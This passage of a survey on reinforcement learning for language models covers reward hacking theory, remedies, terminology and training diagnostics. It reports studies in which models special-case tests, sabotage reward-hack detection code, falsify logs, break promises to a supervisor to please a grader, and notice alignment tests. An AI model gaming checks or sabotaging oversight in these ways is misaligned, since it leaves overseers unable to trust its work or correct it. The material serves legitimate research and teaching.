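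A second gap is that the theorem proves such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. The hack that scores 100 in the table has a reference probability of one in a million, so most runs would rarely sample it. GRPO's normalization also limits the effect of a single extreme score.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true reward indefinitely. But Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors and true reward are not independent. The three-answer example has the same problem, because its largest error, though only 1.5, belongs to an answer with a true reward of 0. Which answers current reward models overrate probably matters more than how extreme their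 scores can get.

### Hacks learned from tests and environments

When rewards come from tests, another concern is what else a model learns along with the hack. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) studied this. The team taught a pretrained model about reward hacks through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it by RL on real Anthropic coding environments they knew were exploitable. One of the hacks made the test program exit early with a code that signals success.

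The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in evaluations outside its training. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Later RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. Researchers call this kind of spread from a narrow behaviour to broader misalignment *emergent misalignment*.

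One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds a line to the training prompt saying that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but misaligned behaviour fell by 75–90%. The reward and the hack were the same with and without the added line, so the misaligned behaviour must depend partly on whether the model treats hacking as permitted. The study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the team gave the model knowledge of the hacks and picked vulnerable environments.

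*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared training setups on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the coding task, the model could see the unit tests, so it could hard-code the expected outputs or alter the checks. GPT-4 judged whether each answer gamed the tests, and held-out tests measured real ability. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

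| Training | Gaming rate | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with averaged reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO with reward model retrained on discovered hacks | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO with adversarial reward auditing | 18.4% | 38.4% |

PPO raised the gaming rate fifteenfold and also improved the held-out score. A rising held-out score is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't gaming the visible tests. If held-out accuracy is the true reward, this result isn't reward hacking under the correlated-proxy definition.

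Beigi and colleagues also trained a model to find hacks in the coding task while evading a detector. Its sycophancy, meaning agreement with users at the expense of accuracy, was 22.5% higher, although nothing rewarded sycophancy directly. This effect is similar to Anthropic's result but much milder, and ordinary training doesn't include pressure to evade a detector.

### Remedies by the part of the loop they change

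An ensemble computes the reward by scoring each answer with several reward models and averaging the scores, sometimes lowering the average where the models disagree. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on the same preferences often make the same ones. In the table, averaging several reward models' scores reduced gaming by 16 points.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) got worse results with an ensemble that penalizes disagreement. They trained models to summarize posts and used a separate gold model to judge the summaries. For Pythia 1B, summaries beat human-written ones 15.7% of the time before RL, 21.0% after Dr. GRPO and only 6.1% after RL with the ensemble. Each reward model in the ensemble was smaller to keep the total size comparable, but using larger ones didn't fix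 the problem.

Retraining the reward model on fresh samples addresses the shift toward unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues extrapolate from their curves to estimate that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds of retraining adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward, but they did not test this.

In adversarial reward auditing, Beigi and colleagues train a classifier on the reward model's internal activations to recognize the hacks that an adversarial policy finds. They then multiply each reward by the classifier's confidence that the answer is genuine. This gave the lowest gaming rate of the PPO runs in the table. However, the multiplication lowers only positive scores. An answer with a score of −2 and a confidence of 0.1 would rise to −0.2. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so their sign is arbitrary.

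Laidlaw and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on $\chi^2$, which grows much faster for answers that are rare under the reference policy. Their bound suggests subtracting $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of $\chi^2$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that this penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference when the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward is weak.

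In the three-answer example, the weight is 0.15, and the best policy gives the correct fix 89% of the time and special-cases the tests 11% of the time. With any KL penalty, the true reward is at most 0.71. The gain over KL was much smaller in real RLHF. True reward was 16.94 with the $\chi^2$ penalty and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The KL runs varied by 0.27 between seeds, so the difference between the two penalties could be due to chance.

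For agents, whether a penalty compares actions alone or combinations of states and actions may matter more than which divergence it uses. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave nearly normal doses at each step still drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual combinations of states and actions raised the true reward from −72.6 to −47.6 (in thousands), while penalizing unusual actions alone didn't improve it. The two approaches are equivalent for single answers, but they differ when an agent's tools respond unpredictably.

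*The advantage.* Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and give less weight to answers whose advantage could easily change sign. If $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of answer $j$ and $\bar h$ is the group's average, the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that flips the sign is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an answer with an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 2 from the average keeps 60% of its weight. An answer at the same distance with an advantage of 0.1 gets a weight of −1, which reverses its update.

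On Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO had a win rate of 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's gold reward peaked at about 100 nats and then fell. Even the peak was below SignCert-PO's final level, so stopping early would not have closed the gap. The advantage held for groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers, but with the KL coefficient at 0.001, gold reward collapsed under both methods. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the win rates were 66.0% for SignCert-PO and 66.9% for Dr. GRPO, so the benefit depends on the model.

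Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate, which developers can't measure in a real project. The method also targets answers whose reward scores are uncertain. A hack with an inflated score and little uncertainty has a large advantage and can keep most of its weight. Rewards from tests have no final layer to perturb, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

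## Words that reinforcement learning and language model researchers use differently

Language model researchers took much of their RL vocabulary from work on robotics and games, but several words changed meaning. Each sentence quoted in the table is true in one sense of the word and can be false in another.

| Word | Meanings | Ambiguous sentence | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The policy, or a machine that generates answers | "The run used 64 actors." There may be 64 machines but only one policy. | Policy, generation worker |
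| Step | A token, a reasoning step, an agent's turn or a weight update | "The hack appeared by step 20." Turn 20 of a run can come after thousands of updates. | Token, turn, update |
| Environment | Everything outside the policy, including the reward, or only the sandbox and tools | "Both runs used the same environment." The tools may match while the graders differ. | Prompts, tools and grader, named separately |
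| Rollout | A full attempt, or a continuation from partway through | "Every rollout starts at the prompt." VinePPO's continuations start mid-answer. | Full run, continuation |

Even "update" needs care. With DAPO's 16 updates per batch, "step 100" in a log can mean 100 updates or 1,600.

*Episode* and *rollout* often refer to the same thing, but a rollout is a sample, while an episode is the span over which rewards count toward the return. "The agent's notes can't affect its reward after the rollout" is true if the episode ends there but false if the episode covers several tasks. Writing "reward counted until the end of the task" avoids the ambiguity. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* distinguishes reward-seeking models that value reward only within the current episode from those that also value later reward. Only the second kind has a reason to hide misbehaviour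 to protect its later deployment.

### On-policy and online

In textbooks, *on-policy* means that the current policy generated the samples, and *online* means that training keeps collecting new ones. The opposites are *off-policy* and *offline*.

| | New samples during training | Fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy wrote them | REINFORCE with one update per batch | Only the first update on the model's own answers |
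| Another policy wrote them | Asynchronous RL with outdated weights | DPO on another model's answers |

Language model researchers often use "on-policy" for any training on the model's own recent answers. This includes asynchronous runs, which the textbook definition excludes because some samples come from older weights. A description such as "samples at most four updates old" is clearer. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments. For example, Chen and colleagues' result on forgetting supports online sampling but doesn't show that every sample must come from the current weights.

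### Models, value functions and verifiers

In textbook RL, a *model* predicts how the environment will respond to an action. *Model-based* algorithms use these predictions, often to plan, and *model-free* algorithms learn without them. "GRPO doesn't use a model" is true in this sense but false if "model" means a neural network. Using the terms "environment model" and "policy network" avoids the ambiguity. "Model-free" describes only the training algorithm, so a policy trained with PPO can still learn to predict what its actions will cause or what a grader will accept.

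A reward model grades an answer, while a value function forecasts the current policy's average reward. The forecast for a given text can change during training as the policy changes, but a frozen reward model's grade for that text stays the same. Using "grade" and "forecast" instead of "score" for both makes it clear which one is meant.

A *verifier* usually means a program, but some writers use RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) more broadly. Wang and colleagues use it for training against checks such as unit tests. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), uses it for any RL that scores outcomes, including with a language model as judge. The claim "The model trained with RLVR, so no language model graded it" is true under the narrow definition but can be false under the broad one, so naming the grader avoids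 ambiguity.

### Temperature and rejection sampling

*Temperature* can mean the sampling temperature or, as Dymetman uses it, the KL coefficient $\beta$. Lowering the sampling temperature makes special-casing rarer when sampling from the reference policy, but lowering $\beta$ makes it more common in the target policy. The terms "sampling temperature" and "KL coefficient" avoid the ambiguity.

In statistics, *rejection sampling* draws exact samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. To sample from the KL-regularized target, it draws answers from the reference policy and accepts each with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. At $\beta = 0.5$, it accepts every special-casing answer, 37% of correct fixes and 5% of broken ones, which amounts to 12% of all draws. The accepted answers are 60% correct fixes, 32% broken fixes and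 8% special-casing, the same proportions as in the target.

Language model researchers usually use "rejection sampling" to mean keeping the best or the passing answers and fine-tuning on them. The term also refers to an exact method for sampling from a target distribution. The claim "rejection sampling removes all the broken fixes" is true of the first meaning but false of the second. Calling the first "filtered fine-tuning" and the second "exact sampling from the target" avoids the confusion.

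### Turner's argument about reward

"The policy maximizes reward" also has two meanings. It can mean that training changes the weights in ways that raise the average reward, or that the trained policy has reward as its goal. The three-answer policy shows that the first can be true without the second. Training makes it special-case the tests, even though it is only three numbers and can't represent a grader.

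The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that RL won't normally produce "reward optimizers". Turner uses this term for agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A note from 2023 limits the claim to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

The first premise is that reward only scales the policy gradient's updates. This doesn't require the policy to represent reward or want it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which doesn't suggest pleasure.

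Turner also argues that what training strengthens depends on what the policy already does. A robot that earns reward for putting trash in a bin is reacting to trash, so the updates strengthen its reactions to trash. Training can strengthen thoughts about reward only after they occur.

Turner answers the common objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal, and seeking red things. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

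Textbook convergence theorems don't close this gap, because they assume the agent explores enough to find the best policy. An agent that explored fully would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, but a real agent may never try the drug.

The last premise concerns an agent that already cares about something other than reward. If a robot cares about collecting trash and understands that pressing its own reward button would train it to press buttons, it has a reason not to press the button, because it would then collect less trash. Turner concludes that reward won't be the main goal of trained agents, though it may be a secondary one.

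The premises about the gradient and selection hold for language models, but the premise about which thoughts come first is weaker because pretraining text is full of discussion of rewards, tests and graders. Turner accepted this in a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, and withdrew the argument that a policy would form other goals before it knew about reward.

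### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented on the 2022 essay that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Lukas Finnveden added that small gaps between reward and any other goal may be enough for this to happen. In RLHF, a model can almost always do slightly better by working out what the human rater will reward.

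Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, answered that early training often can't separate the two goals, so an agent may first come to want task completion and then avoid situations that would change that goal. This argument applies only if the agent has some control over its own exploration. In ordinary language model training, developers choose the prompts and keep updating the model regardless, although the experiments on exploration hacking show that a model can hold back.

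Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objected that it already contained the main idea. On this view, calling reward an "objective" is harmless as long as everyone understands that reward acts only through updates.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern went further and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. A model-free algorithm can produce a policy that pursues reward by learning within a run. Suppose the left arm of a two-armed bandit gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0, and the rewards swap after training. A network with no input keeps choosing left. A recurrent network that sees its past rewards and has trained through many swaps will change arms after a few failures, even though its weights are frozen.

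This shows that policy gradients can produce an agent that pursues reward. It doesn't show that language models do so, but an agent that reads test results during a run receives similar information. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of how reward-seeking might emerge, gives a further reason to expect reward-seeking when training covers varied tasks. A habit such as considering what the grader will reward can help on every task, so if its updates transfer between tasks, it gets reinforced more often than a habit that helps on only one.

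In the later essay, Turner still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce a reward optimizer and says that most observed reward hacking consists of unintended solutions to tasks. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That is evidence against tampering, but it doesn't test whether a model chooses its answers to get a high score from a grader it hasn't tampered with. Turner acknowledges that there was no good experimental test of this.

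### Models that reason about their graders

In 2026 researchers began to supply one, starting with written reasoning. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. During RL for capabilities, metagaming became more common in both alignment and capability tests. One narrower form, remarking that a scenario looked like an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests, although the run didn't train on such tests.

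Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. A keyword search would miss some metagaming, because the model also used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" loosely, so when it wrote about getting a high reward, it could have been using shorthand for doing well, imitating text about AI, seeking reward as a means to another goal, or seeking reward for its own sake.

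In a test where the model could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples in the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight after safety training or only stopped writing about it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader change its behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of each o3 checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Without this conflict, a model might follow the grader's preference because it assumes its developers share it. The models then had to promise a supervisor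 not to use a restricted tool that the task required. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. Preference for the grader over users or developers also tended to grow during RL on neutral choices of coding style, while preferences between other authorities changed little. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to hack rewards raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

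This is good evidence that RL can make a model act on what it thinks a grader rewards. It doesn't establish what Turner's definition requires, because siding with the grader here often meant completing the task. In one transcript that does fit the definition, a user asked for an odd number, but the late checkpoint answered 4 after noticing stray text that described a grader rewarding even numbers. But Højmark and colleagues chose that example by hand, and the definition requires a reliable preference. Their measure also counts models that please the grader for some further purpose.

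Evidence from inside models also supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable environments differently. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. In Claude Opus 4.8, monitoring of internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

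### Reflexes and pursuit

A model can also hack without considering the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the study by Højmark and colleagues, gives the example of a model that marks every difficult test to be skipped. nostalgebraist calls such habits reflexes and contrasts them with flexible pursuit of reward, in which the model changes its behavior when it learns that something else will score well. Claude Fable 5's verbal habits look like reflexes, since they persist after a user has convinced the model that they are unwelcome.

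nostalgebraist also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated at a record rate in tests by the evaluator METR, doesn't cheat in nostalgebraist's own daily software work. The proposed explanation is that models pursue reward mainly when a task looks graded. Schoen replied that models regularly hack ordinary coding tasks too, which nostalgebraist accepted as plausible. One person's experience can't establish how often it happens, but a model's behaviour in graded tests may still be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and the reverse.

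"The model maximizes reward" can therefore stand for several claims that need different evidence:

| Clearer wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training reinforced special-casing | Its rate rose during RL and not in a control run |
| The model reasons about its grader | Transcripts or internal activity |
| The model pursues what it thinks the grader rewards | Its behaviour follows a change in that belief |
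| The model values reward for its own sake | It reliably gives up the task for reward, even when reward serves no other goal |

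## Textbook reinforcement learning and what this research uses

The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, introduces policy gradients in chapter 13 of 17. Most of the earlier chapters teach methods that language model researchers seldom run. Spinning Up, a free course that OpenAI published in 2018, teaches six algorithms, starting with the plain policy gradient, TRPO and PPO. The other three, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, are mainly for robots and other systems with continuous actions.

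### The course comparison

| Topic | What a course teaches | Use on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients | Raising the probability of rewarded actions | Central: PPO, GRPO, RLOO |
| Bandits | Choices with no later states | Central: one answer as one action |
| Importance sampling | Reweighting another policy's samples | Central: repeated updates, outdated weights |
| Imitation | Learning from demonstrations | Central: fine-tuning before RL |
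| Temporal-difference learning | Learning values from later predictions | Partial: PPO's critic, nothing in GRPO |
| Exploration | Trying uncertain actions on purpose | Partial: mostly ordinary sampling |
| Offline RL | Learning from a fixed dataset | Partial: DPO and filtered fine-tuning |
| Dynamic programming | Computing values from known transitions | Rare: mostly proofs |
| Q-learning | Learning the value of each action | Rare |
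| Planning with a model | Searching ahead before acting | Rare: sometimes used to find good answers to train on |
| Continuous control | Actions such as joint angles | Rare: tokens are discrete |

Dynamic programming is impractical for text, even though the transitions are known exactly, which the method requires. It updates every state in turn, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 there are $10^{50}$ different texts of ten tokens.

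Q-learning improves its estimates with the rule

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest estimated value among the next actions, which tends to belong to an action the network overestimates. Suppose every action is really worth 0 and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate averages 0.10 with four actions and 0.44 with 100,000 tokens, and the update passes that error back to earlier tokens. Q-learning also needs action values, whereas a pretrained model supplies probabilities, which policy gradients can adjust directly.

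Some general reinforcement learning courses have begun to include language models. In winter 2026, McGill University taught Q-learning, off-policy methods and policy gradients before a lecture on language models and RLHF. Stanford covered RLHF in the same week as offline RL, while the University of Alberta described its course using the classic topics of bandits, MDPs, planning and function approximation. Stanford's *CS224R Final Projects* lists several student projects that train models on the Countdown puzzle with RLOO.

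### What textbooks leave out

Textbook agents usually start with random behaviour. The main problem is finding a good policy, so standard textbook objectives have no reference policy to stay close to. RLHF starts from a capable model, and Lambert explains that training therefore has to be kept from drifting too far from that model.

Textbooks also treat the reward as a fixed part of the environment. In RLHF, the designer trains a reward model instead. This gives the designer more control over the result, but the reward model can have errors that the policy exploits.

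Textbooks give little attention to baselines built from repeated attempts, such as those in GRPO and RLOO, because a robot can't easily return to exactly the same state to try something else.

Textbook exercises also lack the length effects found in language model training. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, a longer episode means a better score. When a model writes text, the length of its answers also depends on how the code averages token losses. Lambert adds that the balance between short and long answers can flip if the code sums gradients over several small batches before each update.

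Finally, textbook code normally uses one small network both to act and to learn, all in one program. A student who has only run such code has no reason to suspect that two programs could assign different probabilities to the same token.

### How much to learn first

Lambert's advice favours starting with the narrow part of RL that this research uses. In *Q&A 1*, Lambert (2026) names only the basics of language modelling and machine learning as prerequisites for his online course. He lists Sutton and Barto's book and RL courses by David Silver and UC Berkeley as related material. He also encourages students to skip around, since AI agents make the material accessible. The introduction to his RLHF Book, which came out in print in July 2026, is slightly more demanding and assumes entry-level experience with RL. He describes the book as the minimum for trying a toy implementation or reading the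 literature, and says it isn't a comprehensive textbook.

Lambert also considers data the largest factor in whether RLHF succeeds, which is a reason to spend some preparation time on prompts and preference data as well as algorithms.

In the 25-chapter textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) recommends a fuller grounding, even for readers interested mainly in language models. Bista advises them to start with chapters 1 to 11, which run from MDPs through Q-learning to actor-critic methods, before going on to RLHF and reasoning models. Verma takes a middle position, calling the classic books "necessary and not sufficient" because they explain the principles but don't help with a failing language model run.

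There are good arguments for the longer route. Skalse and colleagues' theory of reward hacking covers general MDPs, and a reader who knows only bandits can't follow its proofs. Agents also act over long horizons, which makes discounting, critics and comparisons between states relevant again.

Lambert describes recent recipes that end with *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, in which one model is trained on its own answers, with several specialist models as teachers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten specialists and Kimi K3 used nine. This resembles DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm from 2011 in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches.

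The RL week at ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a London bootcamp for AI safety, has moved toward language models:

| Run | RL topics |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Bandits, MDPs, SARSA, Q-learning, deep Q-networks, plain policy gradient |
| June 2026 | RL fundamentals, policy gradients, PPO, deep Q-learning, RLHF, RLVR |
| October–November 2026 | RL fundamentals, plain policy gradient, PPO, RLHF, RLVR, GRPO, LoRA |

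LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. The 2023 row comes from *Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a teaching assistant's page of talks, so it may not cover the whole week. ARENA's published list for autumn 2026 doesn't include deep Q-learning, but the organizers also said the programme would stay broadly the same, so they may still teach it.

ARENA's 26 participants in June 2026 rated their RL skill at 3.0 out of 10 before the programme and 6.0 after it. They estimated that learning the week's RL material on their own would have taken an average of 3.3 weeks, the longest for any part of the programme, compared with 1.3 weeks for model evaluations. Some participants found the RL lectures too condensed. These figures are self-reported and don't show whether the material on Q-learning helped anyone's later research.

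The advice on both sides comes from experience, not from comparing researchers who prepared differently. For most projects, it makes sense to start with the narrow slice, because it applies immediately to the experiments, and to add textbook chapters as needed. In Sutton and Barto, chapters 2 (bandits), 3 (MDPs), 6 (temporal-difference learning) and 13 (policy gradients) cover most of what applies to this research.

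### Whether RLHF counts as RL

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* that RLHF lacks what makes RL powerful. He compared it with AlphaGo, a program that was rewarded for winning at Go and beat the best human players. An RLHF version would ask people which of two board positions they liked better, then train the program to reach positions that a reward model predicts people will like. Karpathy expected this version to work much less well.

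This is an objection to the reward, since PPO does the same calculation whether the score comes from a game or a reward model. In Go, the proxy reward and the true reward are the same, so further training on it is safe. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, true reward rose and then fell. The original AlphaGo also began by imitating human games, though, so learning from people doesn't distinguish the two cases. Replacing the reward model with tests doesn't fully answer the objection either, because a model can pass tests without doing the task.

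A separate objection is that RLHF usually has one prompt, one answer and no further states. Lambert calls the implementation very distinct from traditional RL, and Samineni and colleagues rely partly on the same point when they claim that GRPO amounts to filtered fine-tuning. Single-answer RLHF can fairly be described as a contextual bandit problem, which Sutton and Barto place between simple bandits and the full RL problem. An agent whose tool calls change what it sees next faces the full RL problem.

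Readers of a paper need to know whether the reward can be exploited and whether actions affect later states, and they therefore can't rely on the label "RL" to find out.

According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, Karpathy later came to doubt RL for language models more generally. Sutton and Silver are more optimistic about learning from experience, and argue that future AI can't just copy human language or judgements. The amount of RL has varied too. Training DeepSeek-R1 by RL took about 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. In RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, Lambert suggests that agents may increase RL's share of the computation.

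### Testing finished models

A researcher who tests finished models needs to understand proxy and true reward, sampling, and the different things "the model maximizes reward" can mean. They can learn to derive the policy gradient later. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, part of an AI alignment course, lists an introduction to policy gradients as optional reading.

One self-test is to work out how common hacks could still be if an audit of 300 sampled answers finds none. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no hacks about 5% of the time, so a rate near 1% is still plausible. At that rate, a million answers would contain about 10,000 hacks.

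Another is to list what two papers must share before their hack rates are comparable, including the prompts, the sampling temperature, the tools and the definition of a hack.

### Studying reward models or DPO

This work requires the Bradley-Terry model, KL divergence and the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective. The basic self-test is to derive that solution without notes. One way is to add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, then set the derivative for each answer to zero:

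$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ times a constant, which must be $1/Z$. For example, suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the target gives the good answer 45% of the time.

Suppose judges prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ three times in four, and DPO fits this preference perfectly with $\beta = 0.1$. The implicit reward gap between the answers is then $\log 3$. Dividing the gap by $\beta$ gives the change in log-odds from the reference model, $10 \log 3$, so the odds of $A$ against $B$ grow by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Forgetting to divide by $\beta$ would give a factor of only 3.

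### Running RL

People who run RL need to understand nearly everything in the training loop, including advantage estimates, clipping, KL estimators, loss averaging and token masks. In a lecture on implementation, Lambert says the hardest bugs are silent mistakes such as wrong masks, stale caches and mismatched array shapes.

Two small tests catch some of these. In the first, every answer gets the same reward under GRPO, with no KL penalty, entropy bonus or weight decay. All advantages are then zero, so the weights shouldn't change. The second test is for agents and changes the stored log-probability of a token that a tool returned. The loss should stay the same, because the mask excludes that token.

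Verma pairs common symptoms with the first things to check:

| Symptom | First check |
|---|---|
| Reward stays at zero | Variation within groups, the code that extracts answers, the format reward |
| Reward is above zero but progress stops | Whether the model can reach a solution at all, how sparse the reward is |
| Entropy collapses, then explodes | Entropy, the spread of rewards, length |
| An evaluation doesn't reproduce | Number of samples, sampling settings, the code that extracts answers |

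On the last of these, Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a model trains with GRPO to fix bugs and gets a reward of 1 if the visible tests pass. KL is measured per answer from the original reference policy, and entropy is averaged per token.

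| Update | Reward | KL (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 600 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.30 | 800 |
| 300 | 0.64 | 7 | 0.24 | 860 |
| 350 | 0.82 | 12 | 0.21 | 530 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 18 | 0.10 | 230 |

Up to update 300, this looks like ordinary learning levelling off. Then reward jumps while answers shrink to about a quarter of their length, so KL per token rises tenfold even though KL per answer rises only 2.6-fold. The policy has started producing text that the reference policy rarely would.

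Several explanations are easy to rule out. Damage from mismatched software would normally lower the reward. GRPO's length bias favours longer wrong answers, but these answers got shorter. If 2% of answers hit the length limit at update 300, fixing that could add at most 2 of the 34 points gained since then.

The next step is to plot the answer lengths at update 350. Suppose they form two clusters, around 860 and 200 tokens, and the short answers always pass. If half the answers are short, the average length should be 530 and the average reward $0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.82$, as in the table. Both curves imply that about 95% of answers are short by update 400, so one new behaviour is replacing the old one.

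This switch is hard to see in the average entropy per token. An even choice between the two behaviours at a single token adds 0.69 nats to the entropy of the whole answer, but only about 0.001 nats to the per-token average when answers average 530 tokens.

The researcher still can't tell from the four curves whether the change is a hack or a shorter, better way to fix bugs. To find out, they have to read the short answers and run all the answers on hidden tests. If the short answers special-case the visible tests, and the hidden-test pass rate falls from 0.60 at update 300 to 0.30 and then 0.03, the model is reward hacking.

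To confirm the cause, the researcher can restart several runs from update 250, half with the original tests and half with test inputs that change on every attempt. If the jump recurs only in the runs with the original tests, the fixed inputs were the loophole.

### Proving theorems

Theoretical work needs the general MDP, including random transitions and discounting, along with probability and some convex geometry. A useful exercise is to prove that expected return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state:

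$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

Here $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Skalse and colleagues' result that nearly every proxy is hackable relies on the expected return being linear in $d_\pi$. Suppose the available policies allow small changes to $d_\pi$ in every direction that the transitions permit. If the proxy and true returns both vary across these policies, then either they rank the policies identically or some change to $d_\pi$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

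A second exercise, from dynamic programming, is to explain what happens to the Bellman update when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, the usual setting for text. The update replaces each state's value with the maximum, over actions, of the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Applying it to two sets of values multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge when $\gamma < 1$. This argument fails at $\gamma = 1$, but if answers have a maximum length, the values are still well defined because they can be computed backward from the last token.
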